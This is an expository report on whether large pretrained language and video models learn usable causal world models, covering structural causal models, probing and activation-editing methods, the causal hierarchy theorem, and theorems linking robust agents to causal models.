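# Do large pretrained models acquire usable causal world models?

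## What a causal world model is and how one would be detected

A large pretrained model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text, images or video before adapting it to any particular task. Language models answer questions about causes and effects, and video models given a clip of a glass rolling off a table show it falling and smashing. Researchers disagree about how the networks do this. Training may have produced a causal world model, meaning internal variables that correspond to things in the world and capture how those things change when someone acts on them. The network may instead be reproducing patterns in what people have written and filmed. Its output would still look causal, because people often write about and film causes and their effects.

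A model could write fluently about causes whether or not it has a causal world model. Sentences like "the glass broke because it fell" appear in training text in many variants, so a network could produce one from the wording alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this difficulty using a distinction from linguistics between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. One of its examples concerns beliefs rather than causes. The early language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories in which a character believes something false, but its scores dropped considerably after small changes to the stories that left the required inference the same. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the worry applies to any test with familiar material. A model's mistakes also need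 not show that it lacks an ability, just as people who stumble over a long sentence still know their grammar.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals on a wet street

Take a city street on weekday mornings. Rain brings out umbrellas, and rain wets the pavement. On some dry mornings a wrong forecast brings the umbrellas out anyway, and now and then a cleaning truck wets the pavement whatever the weather. Three equations describe all this, with each variable either true or false:

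Rain = N₁; Umbrellas = Rain or N₂; Wet = Rain or N₃.

The N terms are noise and stand for whatever the model does not explain, in this example the weather system, the wrong forecast and the truck. Together the equations form a structural causal model (SCM), in which each variable follows from its direct causes and some noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an SCM as four parts: background variables that get their values from outside the model, the variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from Rain to Umbrellas and from Rain to Wet.

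Suppose it rains on 30 percent of mornings, the forecast misleads people on 20 percent and the truck comes on 10 percent, all independently. Someone who sees umbrellas should then give a wet pavement a probability of about 71 percent. Now suppose a bank hands an umbrella to everyone who passes. This intervention, written do(Umbrellas = true), replaces the equation for Umbrellas with a constant, cuts the arrow from Rain and leaves the other equations unchanged. The probability of a wet pavement is now 37 percent, the same as on any morning, because handing out umbrellas does not affect whether the pavement is wet.

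A counterfactual concerns one particular case. This morning the umbrellas were out and the pavement was wet. Whether or not it actually rained, would the pavement have been wet without rain? It would have been wet only if the truck came. Since the wet pavement is some evidence that the truck did come, the probability is 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for mornings in general. Calculating it requires carrying the noise over from the actual morning into the imagined one.

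Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, arranges such questions in three levels, called the ladder of causation. The lowest level, association, covers what one observation implies about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second level, intervention, covers the effects of actions, such as what happens to sales if a shop doubles its price. Past sales data are not enough in general to answer this, because earlier price rises had their own causes and happened under other market conditions. The top level, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache would have stopped without aspirin. Even a controlled experiment cannot answer these questions, because nobody can run the same patient again without the drug. Information from a higher level can answer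 questions at lower levels, but not the reverse.

Whether a treatment appears to help can depend on the rung. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that doctors tend to prescribe for high blood pressure, in a population where that symptom occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among those who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But 25 percent would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40 percent if no one were. Of the patients who didn't take the drug and died, it would have saved about 2 percent. A network that had learned only the first pair of figures could write a fluent recommendation for the drug, even though giving it to everyone would lower survival.

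*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes from this that systems that learn only from observational data, which it says include nearly all current language models, cannot learn more than associations, and that any causal reasoning they seem to do comes from regularities in the data. The limit on purely observational data is a mathematical result. It is more doubtful that this limit applies to language models, because text is full of reports by people who intervened and wrote down what happened. A result about what data determine also does not settle what a given trained network contains, which researchers can examine directly.

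### Prediction, activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Many video models learn in a similar way from images. Some predict later frames from earlier ones, and others learn to restore clips to which the developers have added noise. Neither kind of training gives the network a ready-made variable for something like rain, so if such a variable forms, it forms because it helps prediction.

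"World model" also has looser meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a starting distribution. It notes that every language model fits this definition, because the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the rule appends that token. This is true by construction, and the only world involved is the text. Other researchers use the phrase for what a language model can do when prompted. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts, in words, what a click on a web page would lead to before the system commits to the click. For this report's question, the state has to be that of the street the text describes, and it has to exist somewhere in the network.

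Researchers look for a world model in the network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each position in its input. In a mid-sized language model, each vector typically has a few thousand numbers. A probe is a small second model trained to read some property of the world from these vectors, without changing the network. To look for rain, researchers would collect activations for many passages, label each passage by whether it is raining in the scene, train the probe on some of the passages and test it on the rest. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. A non-linear probe, usually a small network with one or two hidden layers, can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The probe's accuracy is called the variable's decodability.

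Researchers can also change the activations while the network runs and see how the output changes. The simplest method is ablation, which switches some neurons off. Another method trains a linear probe to read a property from the activations, removes the information the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes until none can recover the property. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher saves the activations from a sentence about the capital of France, then runs the model on the same sentence about Germany, replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that the model uses. A variable is editable to the extent that changing the model's internal copy of it changes the output as changing the real variable would.

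### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn a task that researchers then credit to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The linear and non-linear probes did about equally well on parts of speech, scoring 97.2 and 97.3 percent, but on the random tags the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the non-linear probe 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26 points for the linear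 probe and 4.5 for the non-linear one.

Selectivity remains a standard measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as the baseline for probe results. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) made an early objection, arguing that there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorising and that more powerful probes give a truer picture of what the activations contain. Part of this dispute is about what one wants to measure. A powerful probe is the right choice for measuring the total amount of information in the activations. But an early layer may contain the entire input in scrambled form, and a powerful enough probe would find the rain there whether or not the network had worked out anything about the weather. A simple probe is therefore better for detecting world models, though it misses variables that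 the network stores in a complicated way.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a decoder can contribute to measured accuracy. The decoder must locate every object after each sentence of a story, such as one in which Mary picks up the milk and walks to the garden. It first reads who is where and who holds what from the activations of a frozen language model, then applies a fixed rule that a held object goes where its holder goes. It located the objects correctly 46.2 percent of the time when it read each sentence separately, and 98.1 percent after Liu added a component that learns how states persist or change from one sentence to the next. The activations were the same in both cases, so the higher accuracy reflects the language model and the decoder together and provides little evidence about whether the language model itself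 tracks the objects.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, also notes that a probe's score need not reflect how the network produces its output, because researchers train the probe separately. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one such network with 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When a network of the same type started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy was only about 61 percent.

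*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its activations. The researchers removed properties such as part of speech and measured how much BERT's word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much its removal mattered. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap between what is readable and what is used. When a pretrained language model is given sequences produced by a hidden process, it holds an estimate of the hidden state, which a linear probe can read and which steers the output when patched. Simple statistics about which symbol follows which are also easy to read, but the model seems to bypass them when the task requires tracking the hidden state. Millière and Buckner argue that recovering information from a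 system does not show that the system represents it. They compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not represent it.

So a claim that a network uses a representation has to be tested by editing that representation. Edits cause problems of their own, mostly because they can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius r. Patching a single neuron combines the first coordinate of one point in the disc with the second coordinate of another, and the resulting point can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found that three popular editing methods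 pushed activations outside their natural range. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore their direction. Others activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation and happen to produce the expected answer, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that in a real network there is no ground truth about which edits succeeded for the right reason.

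A partial safeguard is to measure how far the edited activations stray from their normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Google's Gemma 3 and found that the edited vectors stayed within the natural variation between inputs. This rules out gross disruption, but the edits could still have activated some dormant pathways. Failed edits are also hard to interpret. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), removing features that should have mattered for a reasoning task barely changed performance, probably because the network held the same information in several places and the procedure missed some of them.

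### The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these lessons into a definition. They start with a world W, such as a living room with a robot vacuum cleaner. An observation function α, here the robot's camera, turns the world into data X. The network f maps X to an output Y, the commands to the motors. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into f₁, which maps X to the space of activations Z at that layer, and f₂, which maps Z to Y.

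A world model is a simplified state M, here the robot's position on a floor plan, together with two functions that lead to it. One, φ₁, goes from the world to M: it is what a person does who looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. The other, g, goes from the activations to M, and is in effect a probe. The definition requires the two routes to agree:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

If we film the room, run the network up to the cut and apply g, we must get the same position as if we looked at the room and marked the plan. Approximate agreement is enough, since real networks are never exact. Both functions must also be simple, so g might be linear, for example, and φ₁ should be easy for a person to describe. Otherwise, a sufficiently complex g could draw the floor plan from any activations that merely preserved the camera image.

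This definition depends on what happens inside the network. A program could predict a tic-tac-toe board without error by looking up the moves in a table of every possible sequence, but Li and colleagues do not think it helpful to call that a model of the game. The definition alone still admits trivial cases, so they add conditions.

A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function reads M directly from the input X. This condition can be hard to meet because lists of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of social relations and geography. For example, the words around "Lyon" resemble those around "Marseille" more than those around "Osaka". Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from a language model, but this left open how much the network had computed beyond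 what word co-occurrence already provides.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, has since measured how well the coordinates of places can be decoded from static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that summarise which words occur together and involve no processing of context. Probes on these vectors accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variance in the coordinates. With vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which do not confuse places that share a name, the figure was 79 percent, and for the language model Llama-2-7B it was about 90 percent on the same places. The language model's typical error was also much smaller, at 758 kilometres against 2,448, but most of its advantage came from assigning places to the right country. When Barenholtz trained the probes without one continent and tested them on it, every method did worse than guessing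 the average position there. Decoded coordinates are thus weak evidence for a learned map, though they do not show that there is none. A similar problem arises with video, because an object's speed can be calculated from its positions in two successive frames.

The matching condition on the output side is that M is "emergent", meaning that no simple function computes M from Y. A network trained to report the weather will have a variable for rain somewhere near its output, so finding one would be unsurprising.

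Li and colleagues' "causal" condition requires that the network use M to produce its output. In the complete form, M determines the entire output, which may be achievable for small networks trained on arithmetic but is unlikely for a chatbot. In the weaker form, M determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers fixed that neuron at one value and unfavourable text when they fixed it at another, although the neuron did not determine which character came next. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models that operate only on some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best. A network may well mix a world model with cruder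 rules of thumb, as later studies found in a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

Li and colleagues use "causal" to mean that the internal state affects the output, whether or not it captures causes and effects in the world. A network could keep accurate, separate records of rain, umbrellas and wet pavement, use all of them in its predictions, and satisfy every condition above, yet still wrongly predict a wet street when the bank hands out umbrellas. Li and colleagues say explicitly that they deal only with the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work.

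### Four conditions for a usable causal variable

To cover causes as well, the requirements have to go further. An internal variable is usable as part of a causal world model if four conditions hold:

1. The network stores the variable. A simple probe reads it from the activations, and does so better than comparable probes on the raw input or on static word vectors.
2. The network uses it. Editing the stored value, without pushing the activations out of their natural range, changes the output as changing the real thing would.
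3. The network's predictions are right under interventions and in new conditions, including combinations that are rare or absent in the training data.
4. Researchers can separate the variable from the others and name it, so that they can change it alone and know what they have changed.

In the street example, a network could meet some of these conditions but not others. Rain, umbrellas and wet pavement appear together in most text and film, so a network might predict well with one internal variable for "rainy scene". A probe for rain would succeed. Editing the variable would turn a dry scene into a wet one with umbrellas, and the experimenters might report that the network represents rain and uses that representation. Suppose someone then gives the network a description of the bank's umbrella giveaway on a sunny day. If the network predicts puddles, it fails the third condition. If it predicts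 a dry street, perhaps because another part of it has learned that giveaways do not affect the weather, it may still fail the fourth, because no edit to "rainy scene" can add umbrellas while keeping the street dry.

Researchers set similar requirements for networks that simulate how a scene changes over time. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change its target without corrupting unrelated parts of the state, and to produce the right sequence of later states, not just change the next prediction. It also compares each edit with random edits and with edits to the wrong target. A harder problem in separating variables is whether the data and the network determine a unique set of them. Researchers approach this problem through causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model so that interventions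 on one correspond to interventions on the other.

Someone who only wants correct answers about interventions needs just the third of the four conditions, however the network produces those answers. Reading a causal graph out of the network requires all four, because each node in the graph must be a variable that the network stores and uses, and that a person can identify.

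## Theoretical arguments about learning causes from text and video

Most of the theory concerns the third condition, correct predictions under interventions. A network that has only observed the world may lack the information it needs to make such predictions, no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

In model A, X is a fair coin, and Y equals X with probability 0.9. In model B, X equals a hidden fair coin U, and Y equals U with probability 0.9. Under either model, X and Y are both 1 in 45 percent of cases, both 0 in another 45 percent, and different in the remaining 10 percent, so someone who only records X and Y can't tell which model is true. The results differ only when someone sets X directly. Y then equals the new value with probability 0.9 in model A, but in model B it still depends on U, which no longer determines X.

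| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A learner with a billion records instead of a thousand could estimate the top row more precisely but would be no closer to estimating the other two.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it compactly. For a given SCM, a higher level of the ladder of causation "collapses" to a lower one if every SCM that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. The SCMs for which this happens have measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution is zero. Ibeling and Icard showed in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) that the interventional level never collapses to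 the associational level. The counterfactual level does collapse to the interventional level in a few cases, such as systems without any randomness.

The theorem applies to data used without assumptions. Someone who already knows that X causes Y and that they share no hidden cause can read the effect of an intervention from the top row of the table. Much of causal inference similarly combines observational data with partial knowledge of the causal graph. But Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more data nor more computing time can replace that knowledge.

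*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much causal information can be missing from a description that answers every observational question. In one family of systems with n variables, a description of fixed length is enough for the observational questions, but answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows as n², roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of variables. Training that rewards only the prediction of observations would not reward a network for storing those extra bits. This is a worst case, though, and the gap may be smaller for the systems that people write about and film.

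### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that the fixed body of text a language model learns from can itself contain causal assumptions, so the theorem alone does not settle whether the model can learn causes. In their example, a researcher could collect altitude and temperature measurements from many cities and mountains and use statistical methods to work out that altitude affects temperature. A language model can learn the same conclusion from Wikipedia without the measurements.

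They formalise this with a meta-SCM. One SCM is "meta" with respect to another if observing the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A country has high chocolate consumption if it is rich and a second coin lands heads, and many laureates if it is rich and a third coin lands heads. Half of the countries with high chocolate consumption then have many laureates. But if a country is forced to eat more chocolate, its chance of having many laureates is still one in four, the same as for countries in general. Getting this answer requires knowing that chocolate does not produce laureates. Another SCM could have a single variable whose value is a causal graph,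 with arrows only from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Observing that value supplies the missing knowledge, and so can reading a sentence in an encyclopedia.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains all the successes of language models. Under their conjecture, a model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact was in its training data and reciting it was the best way to reduce the training loss. Proving this would require finding the meta-SCM behind the training text, showing that reciting the causal facts best reduced the loss, and showing that models do recite them. They judged that only the last step could realistically be tested.

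Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They asked three models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 45 percent correctly, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50 percent and Meta's OPT 20 percent. On 36 questions about everyday physics, the scores were 61, 11 and 19 percent, in the same order. They also asked GPT-3 about every pair of variables in a known causal graph, and found that rewording the question could considerably change the graph its answers produced. GPT-4 later answered all the chain questions and 92 percent of the physics questions correctly, although its training data may have included an early version of the paper.

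Scores like these can't distinguish recitation from reasoning, but a smaller test in the same paper comes closer. It used causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which no encyclopedia describes, and GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had learned the general rule that causes form chains, and that this rule is itself a causal fact from the training text. But if applying a general rule to new cases counts as reciting, then so does much of what people usually call reasoning. Zečević and colleagues themselves compare the models to people, who mostly recall that it is colder at higher altitudes rather than consulting measurements.

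The parrot argument also rests partly on the training objective, since a system trained to predict words might seem able to do nothing else. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy because it mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does. They add that models demonstrably produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They take more seriously the sceptical position that models interpolate, doing well on cases that resemble the training examples and failing on less similar ones.

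### Records of experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem compares worlds that produce the same data. Tables of X and Y would look alike in worlds A and B, but if people lived there, the text they wrote would soon differ, because somebody would set X to 1 and write down what happened. Nine in ten of these reports would record Y as 1 in world A, compared with only half in world B. A network trained to predict the next word of such reports has to learn different probabilities in the two worlds. The theorem still holds for the tables, but it doesn't apply to the text because the two worlds produce different text.

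This reply covers only causal relations that somebody has tested and described, or that follow from such descriptions. It also doesn't rule out errors, because people often describe correlations as causes and, as Zečević and colleagues observe, a model that learns from statements will learn the false ones too.

The reply is weaker for video. Video contains many interventions, such as hands flipping switches and pushing cups off tables, but the frames don't show whether an action is independent of the other causes of what follows. People open umbrellas because it is raining, so ordinary footage of umbrellas is more like the table of X and Y than like an experiment. Video does show the order of events, which rules out some causal graphs, but not those in which a hidden cause affects one thing first and another a moment later.

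A record of experiments can also teach a learner how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained learners that could not act until they were tested. The learners could still acquire strategies for discovering and using causes, particularly when the training data included explanations. Such a learner could work out whether it is in world A or world B with a strategy learned from its training data, such as setting X to 1 ten times and counting how often Y is 1. If it concludes that it is in world A when the count is eight or more, and in world B otherwise, it will be wrong about 7 percent of the time in world A and about 5 percent of the time in world B.

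Lampinen and colleagues make simplifying assumptions about the environment and leave open whether agents could do this in practice without them. They also stress that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners, and that learning by acting can be much more effective. Still, their result means that passive pretraining is not in itself a reason to think a model incapable of causal strategies. But a model has a causal world model of a system only if it already has the system's effects stored, and being able to discover them by experiment is not enough.

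### What an agent that copes with change must have learned

The arguments so far start from the training data. One can also start from what a system is able to do and derive what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The agent's regret is the difference between the expected payoff of the best possible policy and that of its own. Their main assumptions are:

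- The decision does not affect any environment variable that in turn affects the payoff. Labelling an image fits this description, and steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best whatever the environment is like, so the agent has to adapt.
- The agent's regret stays low after every local intervention on the environment variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant.

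The agent may know which intervention has taken place. Knowing this makes its task easier, so it would also need any knowledge required here if it had to work out the change for itself.

Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the policies of a perfect agent determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff. The proof is a recipe for extracting the causal model from the agent's choices, and a bet on models A and B can illustrate it. The agent bets on Y without seeing either variable. A correct bet on 1 pays 2 and a correct bet on 0 pays 1, so the agent should bet on 1 whenever the probability of Y=1 is above one third. The experimenter announces a lottery. With probability q, someone will set X to 1 and leave Y alone, and otherwise someone will set X to 1 and Y to 0. When q is 0 the agent bets on 0, and when q is 1 it bets on 1.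 In between, it switches at the value q* for which

q* × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/3.

The agent switches at 0.37 in model A and at 0.67 in model B. An experimenter who knows the payoffs and observes the switch can solve the equation, which gives 0.9 for model A and 0.5 for model B. A similar lottery with X set to 0 gives 0.1 for model A and 0.5 for model B, so X affects Y in model A but not in model B. In larger systems, the experimenter holds all the variables but one fixed, checks which of them affect the remaining one, and uses the results to build the graph.

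Real agents make mistakes. If the agent in model A has a regret of up to 0.05, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and the experimenter's estimate could fall anywhere between 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt proved that, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and that the recovered graph can miss weak causal links. They also proved that, conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

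None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's choices after interventions are information about interventions. Surprisingly, observing a single decision under many interventions is enough to reveal the causal relations among all the variables that affect the payoff, including ones the agent never sees.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit models A and B equally well, no method can reliably produce the right bets for the agent's actual world. Richens and Everitt state that an incentive to learn a causal model does not make the model learnable. "Learned" here means that the policy contains the same information as a causal model. That information could be spread across the network in a form that no simple probe could read, so the theorem bears on the third condition for a usable causal variable but leaves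 the other three open.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with changes of goal. Their agent sees the complete state of its environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and in which every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen, then switching on the dishwasher, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate for every goal of up to n steps. The agent's policy then determines P, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

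√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.9 and the agent's success rate is 10 percent lower than the best possible, the error is at most 0.14 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps and at most 0.045 for one that can handle 101. At 101 steps, the error is at most 0.06 even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, so long goals are informative even when the agent often fails at them.

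The extraction again works by finding where the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose a button on a vending machine delivers a drink with probability 0.9. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: by pressing the button 100 times and getting at most r drinks, or by pressing it 100 times and getting more than r. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 90, the median number of drinks. The experimenter can infer the probability from the value of r at which the agent switches.

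Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Still, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action, are different because they only need to know which action is most likely to succeed. Such an agent would choose a button that works 90 percent of the time over one that works 20 percent of the time, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 30 and 20. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent put no useful limits on the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

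An agent can also pursue many goals without some of the causal knowledge it would need to handle changes in its environment. Suppose X and Y are parts of the same state and X causes Y. To plan well, the agent needs to know which combinations of X and Y its own actions lead to. It can know this without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because almost any set of transition probabilities fits both directions. The direction matters when something other than the agent's usual actions interferes with one of the variables. An agent could therefore be good at using a machine without knowing what would happen if one of its parts broke.

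### Do pretrained models meet the premises?

A pretrained model has no goals in the sense of these proofs, but Richens and Everitt count prediction as a decision, with prediction error as a negative payoff, so the 2024 theorem could apply to a network that predicts text or video. Such a network is least likely to meet the premise of low regret after every intervention on every relevant variable, because pretraining minimises the average error over a fixed collection, and rare cases hardly affect an average. Suppose that in the street example the bank hands out umbrellas on one morning in 10,000. A model that takes these umbrellas as a sign of rain will give a wet pavement a probability of 71 percent instead of 37. This mistake adds a little over a third of a bit to its prediction error on each such morning, but only about 0.00004 bits per morning on average, so a network of limited size would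 reduce its average error more by improving almost any other prediction.

However, large collections of text describe many unusual circumstances, and a prompt can specify which change has taken place. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change still has some causal knowledge, but less. This weaker version of the theorem seems the right one for pretrained models. The more interventions a model predicts correctly, the more of a causal model its predictions contain, but experiments are needed to find out how many it predicts correctly.

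The 2025 theorem applies more naturally to models that developers have trained further after pretraining than to pretrained models alone. Millière and Buckner point out that developers also train chatbots on example answers and human rankings, which optimises them for things other than predicting text. A model trained to carry out long tasks resembles the agents in the theorem, except that it rarely sees the complete state of its environment. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about the hidden part. If such an agent contains a world model, it may have acquired it during the later training rather than during pretraining.

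The negative result about short-sighted agents does not apply to language models, even though predicting one token at a time may look short-sighted. That result depends on the agent revealing only the action it prefers. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so its output can directly show its estimate of how often the button works.

### The 2026 impossibility proof

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, consider a task in which a model reads a list of correlations and independences among variables and judges whether a causal claim follows. Arguing from the way networks learn, they claim to prove that fine-tuning on correct answers, training on preferences between answers, and giving examples in the prompt must all fail to teach a language model this task as the number of variables grows.

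The proof treats the model as a function that turns each question and answer into a list of features and scores it with a weighted sum. Let B be the maximum length of the vector of weights and κ the maximum length of the vector of features. Let δ measure how far the features of the right and wrong answers are from pointing in the same direction, so that δ is 0 if they point in exactly the same direction. The difference between the two scores is then at most

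Bκ√(2δ).

This follows because a weighted sum can change by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the feature vectors. Roy and Parbhoo then argue that describing d variables takes about d² tokens, while the right and wrong answers differ in only a few of them. So δ shrinks as 1/d², and the largest possible difference in scores shrinks as 1/d. Going from 6 variables to 24 would cut that maximum to a quarter.

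The proof depends on the features staying fixed. This is true in the lazy regime, where training changes the parameters so little that the network only reweights features it already had. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network has to leave this regime to learn new representations, and they do not settle whether doing so would remove the obstruction. A causal world model that forms during training would be a new representation, so the assumption of fixed features rules out the process in question.

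The argument also makes no real use of causality. It is based on how many tokens two texts share, so it would apply equally to any yes-or-no question at the end of a long document. The paper's illustration is also mistaken. According to the paper, a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, produce the same list of correlations but require opposite answers. In this task, however, a claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the list, so the same claim about the same list always has the same answer.

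The experiments don't give the proof much support either. On the original benchmark, with up to six variables, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B reached an F1 score of 92 out of 100 (F1 accounts for both missed and false positives). Roy and Parbhoo built a larger benchmark with 7 to 24 variables, on which the accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model fell from 70 percent on the smallest graphs to 35 percent on the largest. But the correct answer to every test question was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. In the dataset as a whole, the share of "yes" answers rises from 16 percent at 7 variables to 46 percent at 18 and above, so the model may simply have learned to answer "yes" more often for larger graphs.

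Roy and Parbhoo's proposed solution is to have a separate program, rather than the language model, determine the final answer. The model first suggests several candidate graphs. The program then picks the question that would best distinguish them, always of the form "does this variable change if someone sets that one?", and puts it to the model. It multiplies the weight of each graph that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and of each graph that disagrees by 0.1, rescales the weights and repeats. With two equally likely candidates, one answer moves the odds to nine to one. On the original benchmark, this raised the F1 score of the language model GLM-5.1 from 34 to 93 without further training, which suggests that the model can give useful answers to small causal questions even when it fails to combine them.

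Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventions, but nobody sets any variable. The model answers from the same list of correlations as before, and the proof that the procedure finds the correct graph assumes that its answers are right more often than not. The procedure may avoid the bound on a single score, but the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. If the list fits both the chain and the fork, it doesn't determine whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁. The benchmark's variables are just letters, so the model can't use outside knowledge to settle the question.

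## Causal questions put to language models in words

Outside knowledge matters because a causal question can test either causal knowledge or causal inference. Causal knowledge, such as knowing that smoking causes cancer, can come straight from an encyclopedia. Causal inference involves reasoning from given information, such as using a causal graph and a few probabilities to work out whether a drug helps, and can be done equally well if the drug has an invented name.

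The two abilities provide different evidence about whether a model has a causal world model. A world model of the street has to contain the fact that rain wets the pavement, which is causal knowledge. If a question supplies the graph and the numbers, a model could answer it perfectly, writing out every step, without storing anything about rain. A model could also store the fact that handing out umbrellas does not make the street wet and still get the algebra wrong, as many people would.

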